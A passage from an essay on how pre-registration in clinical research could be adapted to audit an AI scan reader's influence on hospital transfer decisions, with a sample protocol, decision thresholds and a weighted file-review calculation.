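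An AI system that drafts incident reports could undo the precaution. If the hospital gives it the complete file, including the death certificate, it may write a history that leads up to the death. The hospital should give it only the documents that the first writer may see.

### What pre-registration has changed in science

Someone who audits a whole department's use of AI has more freedom than someone who reviews a single case, and so more ways to find what he expects. He can look at the weight of advice, the agreement rate, the override rate or the time doctors spend on a scan, for every ward and type of patient. Suppose the AI has no effect and he tries ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one looks significant is

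1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A vendor could search the same ten measures for one that makes its product look harmless. Pre-registration is meant to prevent both. Before seeing any results, the auditor states in a dated record what he will measure and how he will judge it.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, no team had registered its trial before publishing, and 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000 on, every team had registered in advance, and 2 of 25 trials showed such a benefit. In 12 of those 25, the researchers reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they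 might have presented nearly half of the trials as successes.

Registration may not explain the whole drop. Because no early trial was registered and every later one was, anything else that changed around 2000 could also have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin rule out the explanation that later trials compared new drugs with tougher alternatives, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. But there may have been fewer effective heart drugs left to discover.

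*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials of new oncology drugs* reports no such drop in cancer research. Registered trials were as likely to favor the new drug as unregistered ones, even after allowing for sample size and industry funding. One possible reason is that companies were early to register the trials they expected to go well. An AI vendor could do the same by pre-registering audits only at hospitals where its system already performs well.

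In a stricter form, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less creative. Registered reports also tend to contain fewer positive findings. Careful researchers may be more willing to choose this format, so the format probably accounts for only part of the difference.

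A plan also has no effect if nobody files it or follows it. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 studies covering 5,144 trials and estimated that the registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015, long after leading journals had begun to require registration. Researchers don't always follow the plans they file, either. Because the plans were public, Ben Goldacre and his colleagues were able to check 67 trials in five leading medical journals against them. They reported in 2019 that 58 of the trials had departed from their plans in ways that called for a correction.

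None of these studies tested a pre-registered audit of AI influence. The case for one rests on an analogy with clinical trials, which seems to hold when an audit uses many measures and the auditor has a stake in the result.

### A protocol for one hospital

Before auditing whether its scan reader changes transfer decisions, a hospital could file a plan with an outside body. Under that plan, an AI estimate above 50% would count as a recommendation to transfer the patient.

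| Part of the plan | What the hospital commits to |
|---|---|
| Decisions | The next 2,000 emergency head scans, however the patients fare |
| Comparison | Two answers per scan, with the AI's estimate delayed until after the second answer for a random half of the scans |
| Main measure | How much more often second answers match the AI's recommendation when doctors have seen it |
| Size that matters | 5 percentage points |
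| File review | 50 decisions that ended badly and 50 that ended well, in random order, with the results hidden |
| Changes to the AI | If the vendor replaces the model, the hospital reports each version separately |
| Departures | A dated list with reasons, which the hospital publishes with the findings |

The choice of 5 points is a judgment about what is worth acting on. At 20,000 scans a year, 5 points is a net change of 1,000 decisions. If about 80% of second answers would match the AI anyway, 1,000 scans in each half give a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. The hospital can then agree in advance what it will conclude.

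| Difference found | Likely range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6.5 to 13.5 | The AI's influence is large enough to matter |
| 4 points | 0.5 to 7.5 | The AI has some influence, but the audit can't say whether it matters |
| 1 point | −2.5 to 4.5 | Any influence is too small to matter |

Without the agreed threshold, people could argue over the middle row indefinitely. The vendor would call 4 points negligible, a critic would call them statistically significant, and both would have reasonable arguments. The calculation also shows whether the audit is worth running. With 200 scans in each half, the margin would be about 8 points, and even a difference of 10 wouldn't clearly exceed the threshold.

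The main measure shows whether the AI changes decisions, not whether the decisions are good, which is why the plan includes a file review. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 decisions end badly, and that the blinded reviewers find fault with 20 of the 50 failures they read and 5 of the 50 successes. It would be wrong to report that 25% of decisions were poor, because the sample contains far too many failures. The plan should therefore specify how to weight the two groups:

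poor decisions = 100 × 20/50 + 1,900 × 5/50 = 40 + 190 = 230

That is 11.5% of all decisions, and 190 of the 230 ended well. A committee that reviewed only failures would never see those 190, even though the hospital could learn from them before anyone is harmed. The estimate is rough because it depends on five files. A hospital that cares most about these near misses should read more of the successes.

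A plan shouldn't stop an auditor from reporting patterns he didn't plan to look for. If he finds that most harmful changes of mind involve scans from one old machine, he should report it at once as an unplanned finding, then register a test of it on the next few hundred scans. The unplanned finding may justify inspecting the machine, but not blaming the doctors who used it.

The hospital can settle its review procedure before any decision goes wrong, including who removes the result from the file, which criteria apply and in what order the reviewer answers the questions. It can't pre-register the review of a decision that has already gone wrong, because the result is known before that review begins. If the hospital waits for the first death to write the rules, the people writing them will know which ones would clear or condemn the doctor.
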